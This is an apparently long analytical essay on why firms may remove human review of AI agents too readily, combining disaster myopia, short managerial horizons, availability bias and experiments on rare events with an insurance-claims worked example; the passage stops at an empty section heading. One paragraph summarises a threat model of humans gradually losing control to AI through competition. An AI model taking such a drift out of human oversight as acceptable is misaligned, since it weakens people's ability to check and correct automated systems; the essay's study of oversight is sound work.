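# Disaster Myopia and Short Managerial Horizons in Decisions to Remove Human Review of AI

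## What it costs to remove a human check

In human review of AI, a person checks an automated system's output or action before it takes effect and can stop it. For example, a bank clerk might approve a transfer drafted by software, or a programmer might read an AI-written change before it goes live. Review takes time, and firms must pay the reviewers. As AI systems make fewer everyday mistakes, firms have more reason to ask whether they still need review. Reviewers are increasingly left to catch rare automation failures, which are very costly system failures that a given firm should expect about once in ten years or less often.

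Two ideas from economics each suggest why firms might remove human review of AI too readily. Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, large shocks. A short managerial horizon means that a decision stops affecting the manager who made it before all its results have arrived. Whether firms do remove review too readily is an empirical question, but answering it first requires defining "too readily", which takes some arithmetic.

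### An agent that pays insurance claims

The decision to remove human review is most pressing for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction and act on other systems as they go. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain that agents need oversight while they run because their mistakes can be damaging or irreversible. Testing before deployment leaves gaps because developers build agents to be flexible, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

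In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a system of seven AI agents that handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses 250 dollars' worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. One agent plans the work and another monitors data security. Others check that Laura's policy covers the loss, that there was a storm where she says there was, and that there are no signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent summarises all of this for an employee, who decides whether to pay. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," according to Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services. The claim reaches the employee in less than five minutes, while the old process could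 take four days or more.

Once the agents have done their part, the employee is the obvious remaining place to save money. Allianz already does without one for many pet insurance claims in Germany. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that software processed 49.7% of these claims from start to finish in 2025 and passed cases to people when it was uncertain. That later account also describes the Australian safeguard differently, saying that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It leaves open whether a person still confirms every approval, so it does not prove that Allianz has dropped the check. The two arrangements would differ a good deal in cost and also in what they catch, because if people see only the potential rejections, nobody reviews the claims that the system wrongly pays.

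Savings of this kind reach shareholders fast. Insurers publish a loss adjustment expense ratio, which Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) defines as the cost of handling claims divided by gross earned premium. At Lemonade, a New York insurer that credits AI with nearly tripling its claims-handling efficiency, the ratio fell from 13% to 7% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. Larger insurers typically report about 9%, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*. Lemonade (2026) reported a record low of 5% for the second quarter of 2026. These figures don't isolate what a firm saves by dropping review, because the ratio covers every expense of handling claims and Lemonade's premiums were growing by some 30% a year, but they do show that a reduction in claims-handling costs appears in a headline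 figure within months.

A firm's accounts don't show the disasters that a reviewer prevents. If an employee stops a faulty batch of payments, the firm records the employee's wages as a cost and records nothing for the avoided loss. In most years there is no disaster to stop, so the accounts look the same whether or not the reviewer was paying attention.

In one hospital system, too, the gains from AI were easier to measure than the losses. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff for a year as the system introduced AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, which the hospital could measure. But specialists reported that their own judgment was dulling, and one admitted to approving plans too quickly. The standard performance metrics did not capture this, so a manager relying only on them would have considered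 the change a success. The study used interviews, workshops and observed sessions, so it is evidence of what clinicians noticed in themselves and does not count patients harmed.

### When a firm should remove review

The correct rule is short. A firm should remove review only if

yearly saving > (failure rate without review − failure rate with review) × loss per failure.

The failure rate is the expected number of rare automation failures per year, so 0.1 means one failure every ten years on average. The rule comes from comparing the firm's average yearly costs with and without review. With review, the firm pays the reviewers and still bears some expected losses, because reviewers don't catch everything. Without review, it saves the wages but its expected losses are larger. Removing review is cheaper when the wages saved exceed the increase in expected losses, which is the inequality above.

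The loss has to include everything the failure will cost the firm, such as compensation, fines and lost customers. The rule treats a 10% chance of losing 150 million as equivalent to a certain loss of 15 million. That is reasonable if the firm can absorb the larger loss, but if that loss would bankrupt it, review is worth more than the rule implies.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a finer-grained version of this calculation for each action, based on the harm the action does if unreviewed, the cost of reviewing it and the way errors propagate. In one exercise, readers log a week of a real agent's actions and estimate these quantities from the log. That is sensible for frequent, small errors, but a failure that happens at a rate of 0.1 a year has only about one chance in 500 of falling in any given week. The log will almost certainly contain no trace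 of it, so someone has to estimate that part of the calculation by judgment.

### A worked example

Suppose a large insurer lets an agent settle many kinds of claims, including car and property claims, with employees approving each payment. Dropping review would save 8 million dollars a year. A rare automation failure, in which a fault runs for months before anyone notices, would cost 150 million. Nemo could hardly lose that much through its payouts, because at 500 dollars a claim it would take 300,000 wrong payments. The failure rate is 0.02 a year with review, or one failure in fifty years, and 0.10 without it.

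Removing review raises the annual failure rate by 0.08. At 150 million dollars per failure, that adds 12 million dollars a year in expected losses, while removing review saves 8 million. The firm should keep review, because removing it would make the firm 4 million dollars a year poorer on average.

Very few years will look like that average. The firm that drops review gains 2 million dollars a quarter and has a failure in roughly one quarter out of forty, so the decision looks like good management in the other thirty-nine.

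The margin for error is also smaller than the gap between 12 and 8 might suggest. Removal breaks even when the failure rate rises by 8/150, or about 0.053. Managers who correctly put the rate with review at 0.02 will therefore favour removal if they believe the rate without review is below about 0.073. That is about one failure in fourteen years instead of one in ten, and few people could tell from memory or intuition which figure is right. Managers who get both failure rates right but put the loss below 100 million will also favour removal. Smaller errors in both estimates can have the same effect. Managers who set the loss and the unreviewed failure rate each 20% too low will estimate the added expected loss at 7.2 million, and will drop the check.

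Review is worth keeping only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose the employees approve so quickly that they lower the failure rate only from 0.10 to 0.06. Review then prevents 6 million dollars of expected loss a year but costs 8 million, so the firm is right to remove it.

| Arrangement | Failure rate | Expected loss a year | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 0.02 | $3 million | $8 million | $11 million |
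| Cursory review | 0.06 | $9 million | $8 million | $17 million |
| No review | 0.10 | $15 million | none | $15 million |

Cursory review is the most expensive of the three cases, and it is realistic. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop looking closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote, a shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. A firm whose review is cursory can also repair it instead of removing it. On the figures above, repair is the better choice as long as it adds less than 4 million dollars a year to the cost.

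To choose, the firm must know which row of the table it is in, and it can't learn that by counting approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This gives direct evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention, though an error someone thought to plant may be easier to spot than the one that eventually costs 150 million.

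Removing review can also be profitable for a firm that makes no mistake. The example assumes that the insurer bears the whole loss. If customers or other outsiders bear more than 50 million of the 150, the insurer's share falls below the break-even figure of 100 million, and removing review becomes profitable for the firm but is still a net loss overall. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this possibility in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theoretical model, a firm accepts unverified work when it bets that its private cost of failure is below the cost of checking, and the rest of the risk falls on the wider economy. They expect the temptation to grow, because computing power keeps making automation cheaper while the cost of verification depends on scarce human time and expertise. This familiar problem of costs that fall on others is separate from the claim that firms misjudge the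 costs they bear themselves.

### The argument that firms drop review too often

That claim can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Decision-makers believe that the failure rate without review is lower than it is.
2. Their pay and their time in the job usually end before the failure comes.
3. When competitors have dropped review as well, a manager who follows them suffers a smaller personal penalty if things go wrong.
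4. Experience corrects the mistaken belief too slowly, because most years pass without a failure.
5. Each removal that passes without incident becomes the new normal, from which the firm considers the next one.

Therefore, firms remove human review more often than the rule allows.

The conclusion does not need every premise. In the running example, it is enough that managers either mistakenly put the unreviewed failure rate at 0.07 or know the true rate but expect to be working elsewhere when the failure comes. Both firms make the same decision, but better estimates would help only the first. The second would have to change how it pays its managers. In both, imitation weakens a manager's personal reason for caution. Slow experience explains why a false belief could survive for years in a firm full of competent people, and the drift in what counts as normal explains how a modest first step,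 such as letting the agent pay for spoiled food unsupervised, could end with nobody checking the large claims either.

The argument could fail even if most of its premises are true to some degree, because its conclusion depends on the balance of all these forces. Managers might overestimate a risk after reading about a vivid failure, or keep a useless check because they fear blame for abolishing it. Both would push firms towards too much review. A firm's decision to stop reviewing is also not evidence of error by itself, since the firm with the cursory reviewers was right to stop. Showing that a decision was a mistake requires some knowledge of the failure rates or of how the firm reached the decision.

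### Competition and the price of failure

A firm's mistake about its own costs would ordinarily hurt only its shareholders, but competition can push other firms into the same mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, without any sudden seizure of power by AI. As AI systems become better and faster at making decisions, the paper expects firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, possibly until they can no longer compete. In the running example, this could happen even if oversight is worth its cost. A rival without review can undercut the careful insurer by 8 million dollars a year, and may do so for a decade before it suffers a failure, by which time the careful insurer may have dropped its own review.

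Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that markets will discourage firms from handing over too much to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that requiring a person to approve every action tends to lead to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor, and they put more faith in audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. But they expect the risks of handing over too much to act as a "natural check", because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead; Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind; Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax, had to sell it. They believe safety was part of the cause and give regulators some of the credit.

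The Cruise example is a good one, but it shows punishment after the event. The prospect of losing its licence did not make Cruise cautious enough to keep it. Road accidents are also frequent and public compared with a failure expected once in ten years, so a self-driving company finds out fairly soon whether it has been careless. An insurer may not find out during the career of anyone who made the decision. The prospect of costly failures will restrain such a firm only if someone, perhaps a manager, a board, an insurer or a regulator, compares the added expected loss of 12 million dollars a year with the 8 million saved while the reviewers are still in their jobs.

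## Disaster myopia: how quiet years lower the perceived chance of disaster

Someone has to estimate how often the unreviewed agent will fail in order to weigh the insurer's saving of 8 million dollars a year against 12 million of added expected loss. *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) gives a reason to expect such estimates to fall during quiet years. Guttentag and Herring wanted to explain why large banks had lent so much to countries that then struggled to repay. Their theory does not cover software, but it is the fullest account of how capable people in profitable firms could come to ignore a disaster that is still coming.

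### How a small probability becomes zero

The theory starts from an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty. Under pure risk, people know an event's probability with complete confidence, as they do for a fair coin, while under pure uncertainty they know nothing about the probability. Most events lie somewhere between, depending partly on how well people understand the causes and partly on how often the event happens compared with how often its causes change. A flood that comes once in 25 years is close to pure risk if the land and climate stay the same, because several centuries of records will contain plenty of floods. A debt crisis that comes equally often is close to pure uncertainty, because the economic conditions that produced the last one will probably have changed before the next.

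The economists Guttentag and Herring use the word "shock" for events that are very infrequent and potentially very large. Experience can't be relied on to correct people's beliefs about shocks, so they drew on psychology to identify two rules of thumb that people use instead. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, which gets harder as time passes since the last one. Under the threshold heuristic, people treat a probability as zero once it falls below some low level. This second rule is a way of rationing attention and comes from the work of the economist Herbert Simon.

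Together, the two rules lead decision-makers to think a shock is less likely the longer the firm goes without one, and at some point to stop considering it at all. Meanwhile, they let the firm's exposure grow and its ability to absorb losses shrink. The firm is therefore most fragile after a long calm, when its managers feel safest.

Herring, in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, later graphed this, with the true probability as a flat line. The perceived probability falls below that line, then jumps above it after a shock, because another disaster is suddenly easy to imagine. He also defends the threshold heuristic up to a point, since anyone who tried to allow for every meteor strike, nuclear war and pandemic would never decide anything. The heuristic becomes dangerous when the perceived probability has fallen but the true probability has not.

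In the running example, even mild disaster myopia would be enough to make managers favour removing human review. Managers who start with the correct estimate of the failure rate without review, 0.10 a year, will favour removing it once their estimate falls below about 0.073.

### The banks' foreign loans in 1982

The shock Guttentag and Herring had in mind was the debt crisis of August 1982. Four months after it began, nine major American banks had 29 billion dollars of capital between them to absorb losses. Their claims on Brazil equalled 48.8% of that capital and their claims on Mexico 45.2%, so a total loss on those two countries alone would have used up almost all of it. Claims on South Korea equalled another 25.8%, on the Philippines 13.1% and on Chile 11.0%. Eight of the ten largest American banks disclosed loans to five troubled countries that exceeded their equity, and at three of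 the eight the loans were more than twice their equity.

Large exposures don't by themselves show bad judgement. The two largest in the same table were to Japan, at 73.3% of capital, and the United Kingdom, and neither country was in difficulty. How the banks judged the odds of default matters more, but the evidence on that is thinner. Guttentag and Herring cite the economist Sebastian Edwards, who inferred perceived default probabilities from the interest margins on loans to five Latin American countries. Between 1976 and 1980 the perceived probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, barely rose for Brazil and rose significantly only for Venezuela, while the true danger was probably increasing. But margins are an imperfect guide to belief, since they would also narrow if banks competed harder or expected a government rescue.

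Memories of country defaults had had time to fade. The last wave was four decades earlier, and most of the bankers who remembered it had left. The rest could tell themselves that the world had changed because the International Monetary Fund now existed. Foreign lending also looked safer than domestic lending. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank's losses averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic ones. But long calm periods in foreign lending had ended badly before. Of some 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had any interruption of payments during that decade, but by 1937, 84% of the bonds were at least partly in default.

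A bank could have corrected its beliefs by paying for better information, so Guttentag and Herring look for conditions that make such information seem not worth buying. One is a bank's belief that it can get out quickly. Banks kept their foreign loans short-term, reasoning that they would see trouble coming and decline to renew. A single well-informed bank may manage this, but all of them together can't, because a debtor country can seldom repay much of its debt at short notice. Expecting a government rescue also makes information seem less worth buying, as does paying loan officers for this year's revenue when they are likely to have changed jobs before the loans go bad.

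Warnings had little effect once the exposures were large. Banks made many new short-term loans just before the crisis, and some of this money helped residents of the borrowing countries move their savings abroad. The banks should have noticed, because they were receiving those savings as deposits. Guttentag and Herring attribute this to cognitive dissonance, which leads people to dismiss evidence that their past decisions were unwise.

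### Why competition may not correct the mistake

Competition disciplines firms whose mistakes show up often. In Herring's example of consumer lending, bad loans are frequent, so a lender who judges borrowers badly soon loses money. But when the loss comes once in several decades, a careless lender can look better than a careful one for most of a career.

Guttentag and Herring also argue that competition may drive out the careful firm. A bank that charges extra to build a reserve against a shock will lose customers to banks that ignore the shock. Herring later argued that a prudent lender can't charge much more than its rivals, so it must either lend at a price it thinks too low or leave the market. The apparent profits also attract newcomers. From 1973 to 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for Euroloans, large international bank loans, for the first time. When the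 Group of 30, a body of senior financiers and academics, surveyed banks about the pressure on their margins, 70% rated aggressive pricing by new entrants as very important.

Those figures support the claim that newcomers pushed prices down, but they give less support to the claim about survival, since Guttentag and Herring don't identify a careful bank that had to leave. In the insurance example, a rival without review has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of going ten years without a failure. Whether the careful insurer stays in business until the rival has a failure depends on how 8 million dollars compares with its profits. A big insurer with healthy margins could bear that cost for a long time, but a small one might not last three years.

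### Misjudging the odds and being shielded from them

Guttentag and Herring point out that even managers who perceive the probability of disaster without bias may take excessive risks with the firm because of their personal interests. The gap between what the firm stands to lose and what the manager stands to lose widens when shocks are rarer and people change jobs more often.

Two managers at the insurer could therefore write identical memos recommending that it drop human review, one because she underestimates the failure rate and the other because he plans to leave the company. Better evidence about the failure rate would sway only the first manager.

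*Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) shows how easily an outsider can mistake poor incentives for disaster myopia. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, recalled a seminar before the financial crisis at which officials asked banks what disasters they tested themselves against. The tests were very mild, and the officials wondered if disaster myopia was the cause. One banker had a simpler explanation. Staff had no incentive to show management a severe test, because in a shock that bad they would probably lose their bonuses, and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is one person's remark, recalled after the event, but it shows why mild tests aren't enough to establish disaster myopia, since bankers who could imagine a crash would run them too.

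The two causes can also reinforce each other. Loan officers whose pay depends on this year's lending have no reason to look for evidence that it might be dangerous. If they don't look, they may go on sincerely believing that it is safe, so their pay will have helped sustain an honest mistake.

### Risks that good news hides

Haldane's speech also describes a kind of disaster myopia that can occur even when nobody forgets past disasters. Banks had built their risk models on data from 1998 to 2007, an unusually calm period he calls the Golden Decade. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied about four times as much as it did in those years, and inflation seven times as much. Haldane calculated that someone who sold insurance against a fall in British share prices in 2007, relying on data from the calm decade, would have charged about 45% too little for ordinary cover and nearly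 90% too little for cover that paid out only if prices halved. The error was largest for the rarest losses because a short sample is most likely to miss them. He also suggested, half-seriously, that risk managers might start treating a crisis as impossible after ten years, because crises had struck in 1987, 1998 and 2007, but this is little more than a guess, since three crises give only two intervals.

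In *Neglected Risks*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) instead model investors who give too much weight to whichever outcome the latest news has made relatively more likely. How much they discount the other outcome depends on a parameter δ, which ranges from 0, where they forget that outcome altogether, to 1, where they are fully rational.

Suppose investors initially give an asset a 40% chance of ending in a loss, then receive three pieces of good news. In the model, the correct revised chance is 0.4/(1 + 3), or 10%, which means odds of nine to one against a loss. With δ at 0.25, investors multiply the odds of a loss by a quarter, so they put the chance at about 2.7%. The good news justified lowering the estimate, but only to 10%.

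In the model, a few warnings may change nothing. In the extreme case, with δ close to zero, the investors in this example ignore bad news as long as it arrives less than once for every nine pieces of good news. Above that rate, they make the opposite error and treat the loss as certain. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that this could be why investors reacted little to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 and then panicked when Lehman Brothers failed.

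This theory is closely related to disaster myopia, but the two make different predictions. For Guttentag and Herring, time without a shock is enough to lower the believed probability of one. In the newer model, a quiet period distorts beliefs only if it brings news of improvement. Investors in that model can also overlook a fairly likely loss if it doesn't seem to fit recent events.

### Is there any evidence beyond hindsight?

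Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia, even after a shock. If no one knows the true probability of a disaster, no one can prove that a bank underestimated it, and a single disaster is weak evidence. Suppose the insurer's managers put the failure rate at 0.05 per year and a failure occurs within three years. The chance of a failure in that time was about 14% if they were right and about 26% if the true rate was 0.10. The failure should make everyone more suspicious of the managers' estimate, but it falls far short of refuting it.

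They compare themselves to doctors who could recognize a disease by its symptoms before anyone had found its cause. The most useful symptom they name is a bank's ignorance of how much it has lent to a country, because such a bank has probably not thought about what would happen if that country stopped paying.

Guttentag and Herring also anticipated the charge of hindsight, and they have a fair answer to it. In May 1980 they wrote that the probability of a shock in international lending appeared to be rising, and in 1981 they argued in a published debate with a Citibank executive that a global debt crisis was looming. About a third of the 1986 essay examines big banks' reliance on short-term borrowing that lenders could withdraw within days, a danger that had not yet produced a general crisis. Continental Illinois had financed 82.5% of its long-term assets this way shortly before a run brought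 it down in 1984. Morgan Guaranty's figure was 81.6%. Guttentag and Herring thought it very unlikely that banks would change their habits much without a major shock. The crisis that began in 2007 was largely a crisis of this kind of funding. That counts in their favour, although their warning gave no date or probability and had 21 years to come true.

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tested the idea on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured each bank's risk-taking by dividing its liquid assets by its liabilities other than short-term funding, and estimated how far earlier risk-taking and economic conditions explained the current level. Risk-taking persisted from one year to the next. It rose from the middle of the decade until 2007, then fell in 2008 and 2009, and it was higher when growth was strong and markets were calm. They conclude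 that the crisis shows disaster myopia.

The results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. The study didn't measure what bankers believed, and bankers who understood the danger but expected a rescue could have produced the same rise and fall. The ratio is also hard to interpret because it rises both when a bank relies less on long-term funding, which makes it riskier, and when it holds more liquid assets, which normally makes it safer.

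A better test is what people do when their own money is at stake but their bonus isn't. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to trace the personal house purchases of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, the business of turning home loans into tradable securities. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who had no special knowledge of housing. If the managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least avoided buying more property. Instead, between 2004 and 2006, they bought second homes and traded up to more expensive ones, and overall they did significantly worse on their housing than the other groups.

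This is the strongest evidence here that mistaken beliefs contributed to the crisis, because a trader gains nothing at work by overpaying for a holiday house. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see whether the managers had hedged elsewhere, and that a belief about house prices in general is not a belief about the riskiest mortgages. The purchases also don't show why the managers were optimistic. Either fading memories of earlier crashes or a run of good news would explain it.

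Investors in surveys, by contrast, overestimate the chance of a crash. According to NBER's *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*, a summary of research covering 1989 to 2015, the median investor saw a 10% chance of a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 within the next six months, while the historical frequency was 1.7%. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) reports that estimates remain far above the historical frequency and that the excess is associated with strongly negative emotions. These answers are hard to reconcile with the view that people always neglect rare disasters. Part of the explanation may be that the survey named two famous crashes, which brings a crash to mind, whereas nothing in a loan officer's ordinary week does. That would be consistent with the availability heuristic, and it would mean that the heuristic can raise estimates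 as well as lower them.

These studies support a narrower claim than the original theory. People close to a danger can sincerely underrate it and harm themselves greatly by doing so. It is much less certain whether their estimates fall because time has passed, and whether those estimates then reach zero.

### From bank loans to AI agents

The part of the theory about changing causes applies more strongly to AI than to banks. Suppose the insurer's supplier replaces the model behind the agent every six months. At a failure rate of 0.10 a year, about 19 in 20 versions would be replaced without having caused a disaster. Anything the insurer learned from a disaster would be about a model it was about to replace. The insurer's situation is much closer to pure uncertainty than the flood plain is, and probably closer than sovereign lending.

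The part about fading memory applies less well. Bankers' memories of the 1930s could fade by the 1970s, but an insurer that has never suffered a catastrophic agent failure has no such memory. Its managers must base their first estimate of the risk on something else, perhaps information from the supplier or news of an accident at another company, and that estimate could easily be too high.

The model of Gennaioli and colleagues is a better guide here, because firms that use AI receive a lot of good news. Each version makes fewer everyday mistakes than the last. That may well reduce the chance of a disaster too, so managers would be right to lower their estimates somewhat. But they would be wrong to assume that progress on common errors means equal progress on rare ones. In *The Flattening*, a student prize essay, Hatmi (2026) argues that the two can even move in opposite directions. In his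 account, AI improves the average decision but makes people's mistakes more alike, because employees defer to it even when it is wrong. He argues that this raises the chance of a very large loss, which ordinary productivity figures don't show. Hatmi proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure how often such losses occur.

Frequent new versions allow a test for selective use of evidence that the banking case lacked. If a change of model makes old evidence less relevant, it should make past successes less relevant as well as past failures. A manager who dismisses last year's accident because "that was the old model", but still counts five years without a disaster across several old models, is using the evidence selectively. Bankers did something similar when they discounted the defaults of the 1930s and relied on the low losses of the 1970s. Minutes and risk assessments written before a decision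 could show whether managers do this, even if the true failure rate is unknown.

A firm may also believe in a quick exit, thinking it can safely drop review because it can bring the reviewers back at the first sign of trouble. But in the running example, nobody notices the fault for months, and by then much of the money is gone. The expectation of a government rescue matters less here, since a state that would save a large bank has little reason to rescue an insurer that has overpaid its customers.

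*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI systems, notes that most studies of these biases look at consumers or don't separate them from firms. It adds that research on managers has found the same biases. Companies have committees, actuaries and written procedures that a household buying flood insurance lacks. These might correct an estimate of risk that has fallen too low during quiet years, or they might repeat it in a more official form.

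An insurer can run a test that the banks of 1982 could not, since they had no way to test the effects of a Mexican default. It can feed its agent faulty claims in a test system and see how much the agent would pay out before anything stopped it. The test won't reveal the yearly failure rate, but it can help the insurer estimate the possible loss and find some of the ways a failure could begin. If the insurer drops review without trying such a test, it shows the symptom that Guttentag and Herring thought most telling, though an outsider would still not know whether its managers had failed to imagine the disaster or had preferred not to look.

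## Why the same rare event is underrated by some people and overrated by others

The availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, is half of the theory of disaster myopia, but it can raise an estimate as easily as lower it. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the heuristic with ten studies. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

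A second experiment used a recorded list of 39 names. Some people heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, while others heard 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When the psychologists asked whether the list contained more men or women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down as many names as they could remember. Their lists contained 12.3 famous people on average, but only 8.4 of the others.

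Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a fair guide to frequency, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. The heuristic misleads people when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example easy or hard to remember.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which of two causes of death killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many. Explaining these biases to people did not enable them to correct their answers. People exaggerated dramatic causes, but they also tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate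 common ones, so a rare cause could seem more common than it was even if it was not especially vivid.

### Stated odds and experienced odds

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, seems at first to contradict disaster myopia. The usual way to value a gamble is to multiply each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, people instead multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight", which is larger than the probability when the probability is small. This helps to explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

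If managers behaved this way, they would keep human review for too long. In the running example, removing review adds about an 8% chance each year of losing 150 million dollars. Managers who gave that 8% a weight of 15% would pay up to 22.5 million dollars a year for review that reduces the expected annual loss by only 12 million.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, noticed that the evidence of people overweighting rare events came from experiments in which researchers told participants the odds. This was true of all 226 choices between a gamble and a sure thing covered by an earlier review. Outside a laboratory, people are rarely told the odds and have to rely on what has happened to them so far.

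To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave the same six problems to two groups of students at the Technion in Haifa, 100 students in all. One group read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The other saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and had to learn about the options by pressing them. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random with that option's actual odds. Students in this group could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one option to play for real money.

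In the problem most like the insurer's, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2 points, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

When the 32 points were a prize instead of a loss, 48% of the readers gambled on winning them, but only 20% of the button-pressers did. A greater taste for risk therefore doesn't explain the button-pressers' choices. They gave less weight than the readers to the rare outcome, whether it was good or bad. This difference between the two ways of learning is now called the description-experience gap. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, although only 25 people in each group answered each problem.

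Most of the button-pressers had stopped too soon. Half of them pressed 15 times or fewer per problem, or about seven times per button. In the problem with the 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 never saw the prize. Pressing a few more times would not have fixed this, because in small samples more people see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and the rare outcome has a 10% chance, 285 will see it exactly twice, which is the expected number. Another 323 will see it more often than that, and 392 will see it once or never.

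The outcomes students saw affected their choices. Among students who saw a rare bad outcome less often than its true odds implied, 92% chose the option that carried it, compared with 50% of those who saw it at least as often as the odds implied. Someone who has pressed a button seven times without losing anything isn't irrational to think well of it, but seven presses is a small sample.

### How large the gap is and what causes it

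Later studies found a smaller gap on average. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined the original data from dozens of experiments, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. On this measure, the gap almost disappeared when both options were gambles. When one option was a certain outcome, the gap was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer events. Small samples were the biggest cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of trials.

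It isn't obvious which kind of choice the insurer faces. Keeping review costs 8 million dollars a year for certain but still leaves a failure rate of 0.02, so both options are gambles and the gap should be small. But managers may think of reviewers as a guarantee, and they would then see a choice between a certain cost and a gamble, where experience makes the most difference.

Missing information explains only part of the gap. The gap still averaged 14.8 points in studies that reduced or removed sampling error, using methods such as making people sample 100 times or arranging the outcomes to match the true odds. Wulff and colleagues also looked at trials in which people happened to see outcomes at very nearly their true frequency, and found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

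One possible explanation for the remainder is that people give more weight to whatever happened last. Of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine found no effect and two found the opposite. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a stranger pattern in experiments where people make the same choice many times. After a rare event, people give it less and less weight for about three rounds, as if it could not happen again so soon. Its weight then climbs to a peak 12 to 15 rounds later before falling again. Laboratory rounds last seconds, so these counts don't predict how long the same changes would take in a company.

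Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), economists at Nottingham, doubt that experience makes people underweight rare events at all. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, they had 198 people value gambles based on decks of coloured cards. One group read the percentages. Three groups turned over every card in a 40-card deck, so they saw each colour in exactly the right proportion. The last group turned over only 18 cards, so they necessarily saw the wrong proportions. The overall gap between description and experience was 9.35 points, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. Of the possible causes they tested one at a time, only seeing too few of the rare cards had a statistically significant effect.

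They then estimated how much weight people gave to each outcome. In a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 16 pounds and a 10% chance of winning nothing, people who read the odds gave winning nothing a median weight of about 0.25, far more than its probability of 0.10. People who turned over the whole deck and could look back at a record of the cards also overweighted it, at about 0.27. But among people whose 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour, the median weight was below 0.01.

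On this view, people who have seen rare events in their true proportion give them too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, but small samples hide this tendency. The Nottingham economists found hints of a second cause. When participants had no record of the cards they had seen, they gave less weight to rare prizes than people who had read the odds, perhaps because they had forgotten some of the cards. Participants could not lose money, so the experiment tested fear of missing a prize, not fear of a loss.

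The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Wulff and colleagues measured a difference between groups, which could remain even if both groups overweighted rare events, as long as the readers did so more. Researchers agree that people who have seen too few of the rare events underweight them. They disagree about people with a complete and accurate record, which no insurer will have for a failure that comes once in ten years.

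### Five years of running an agent

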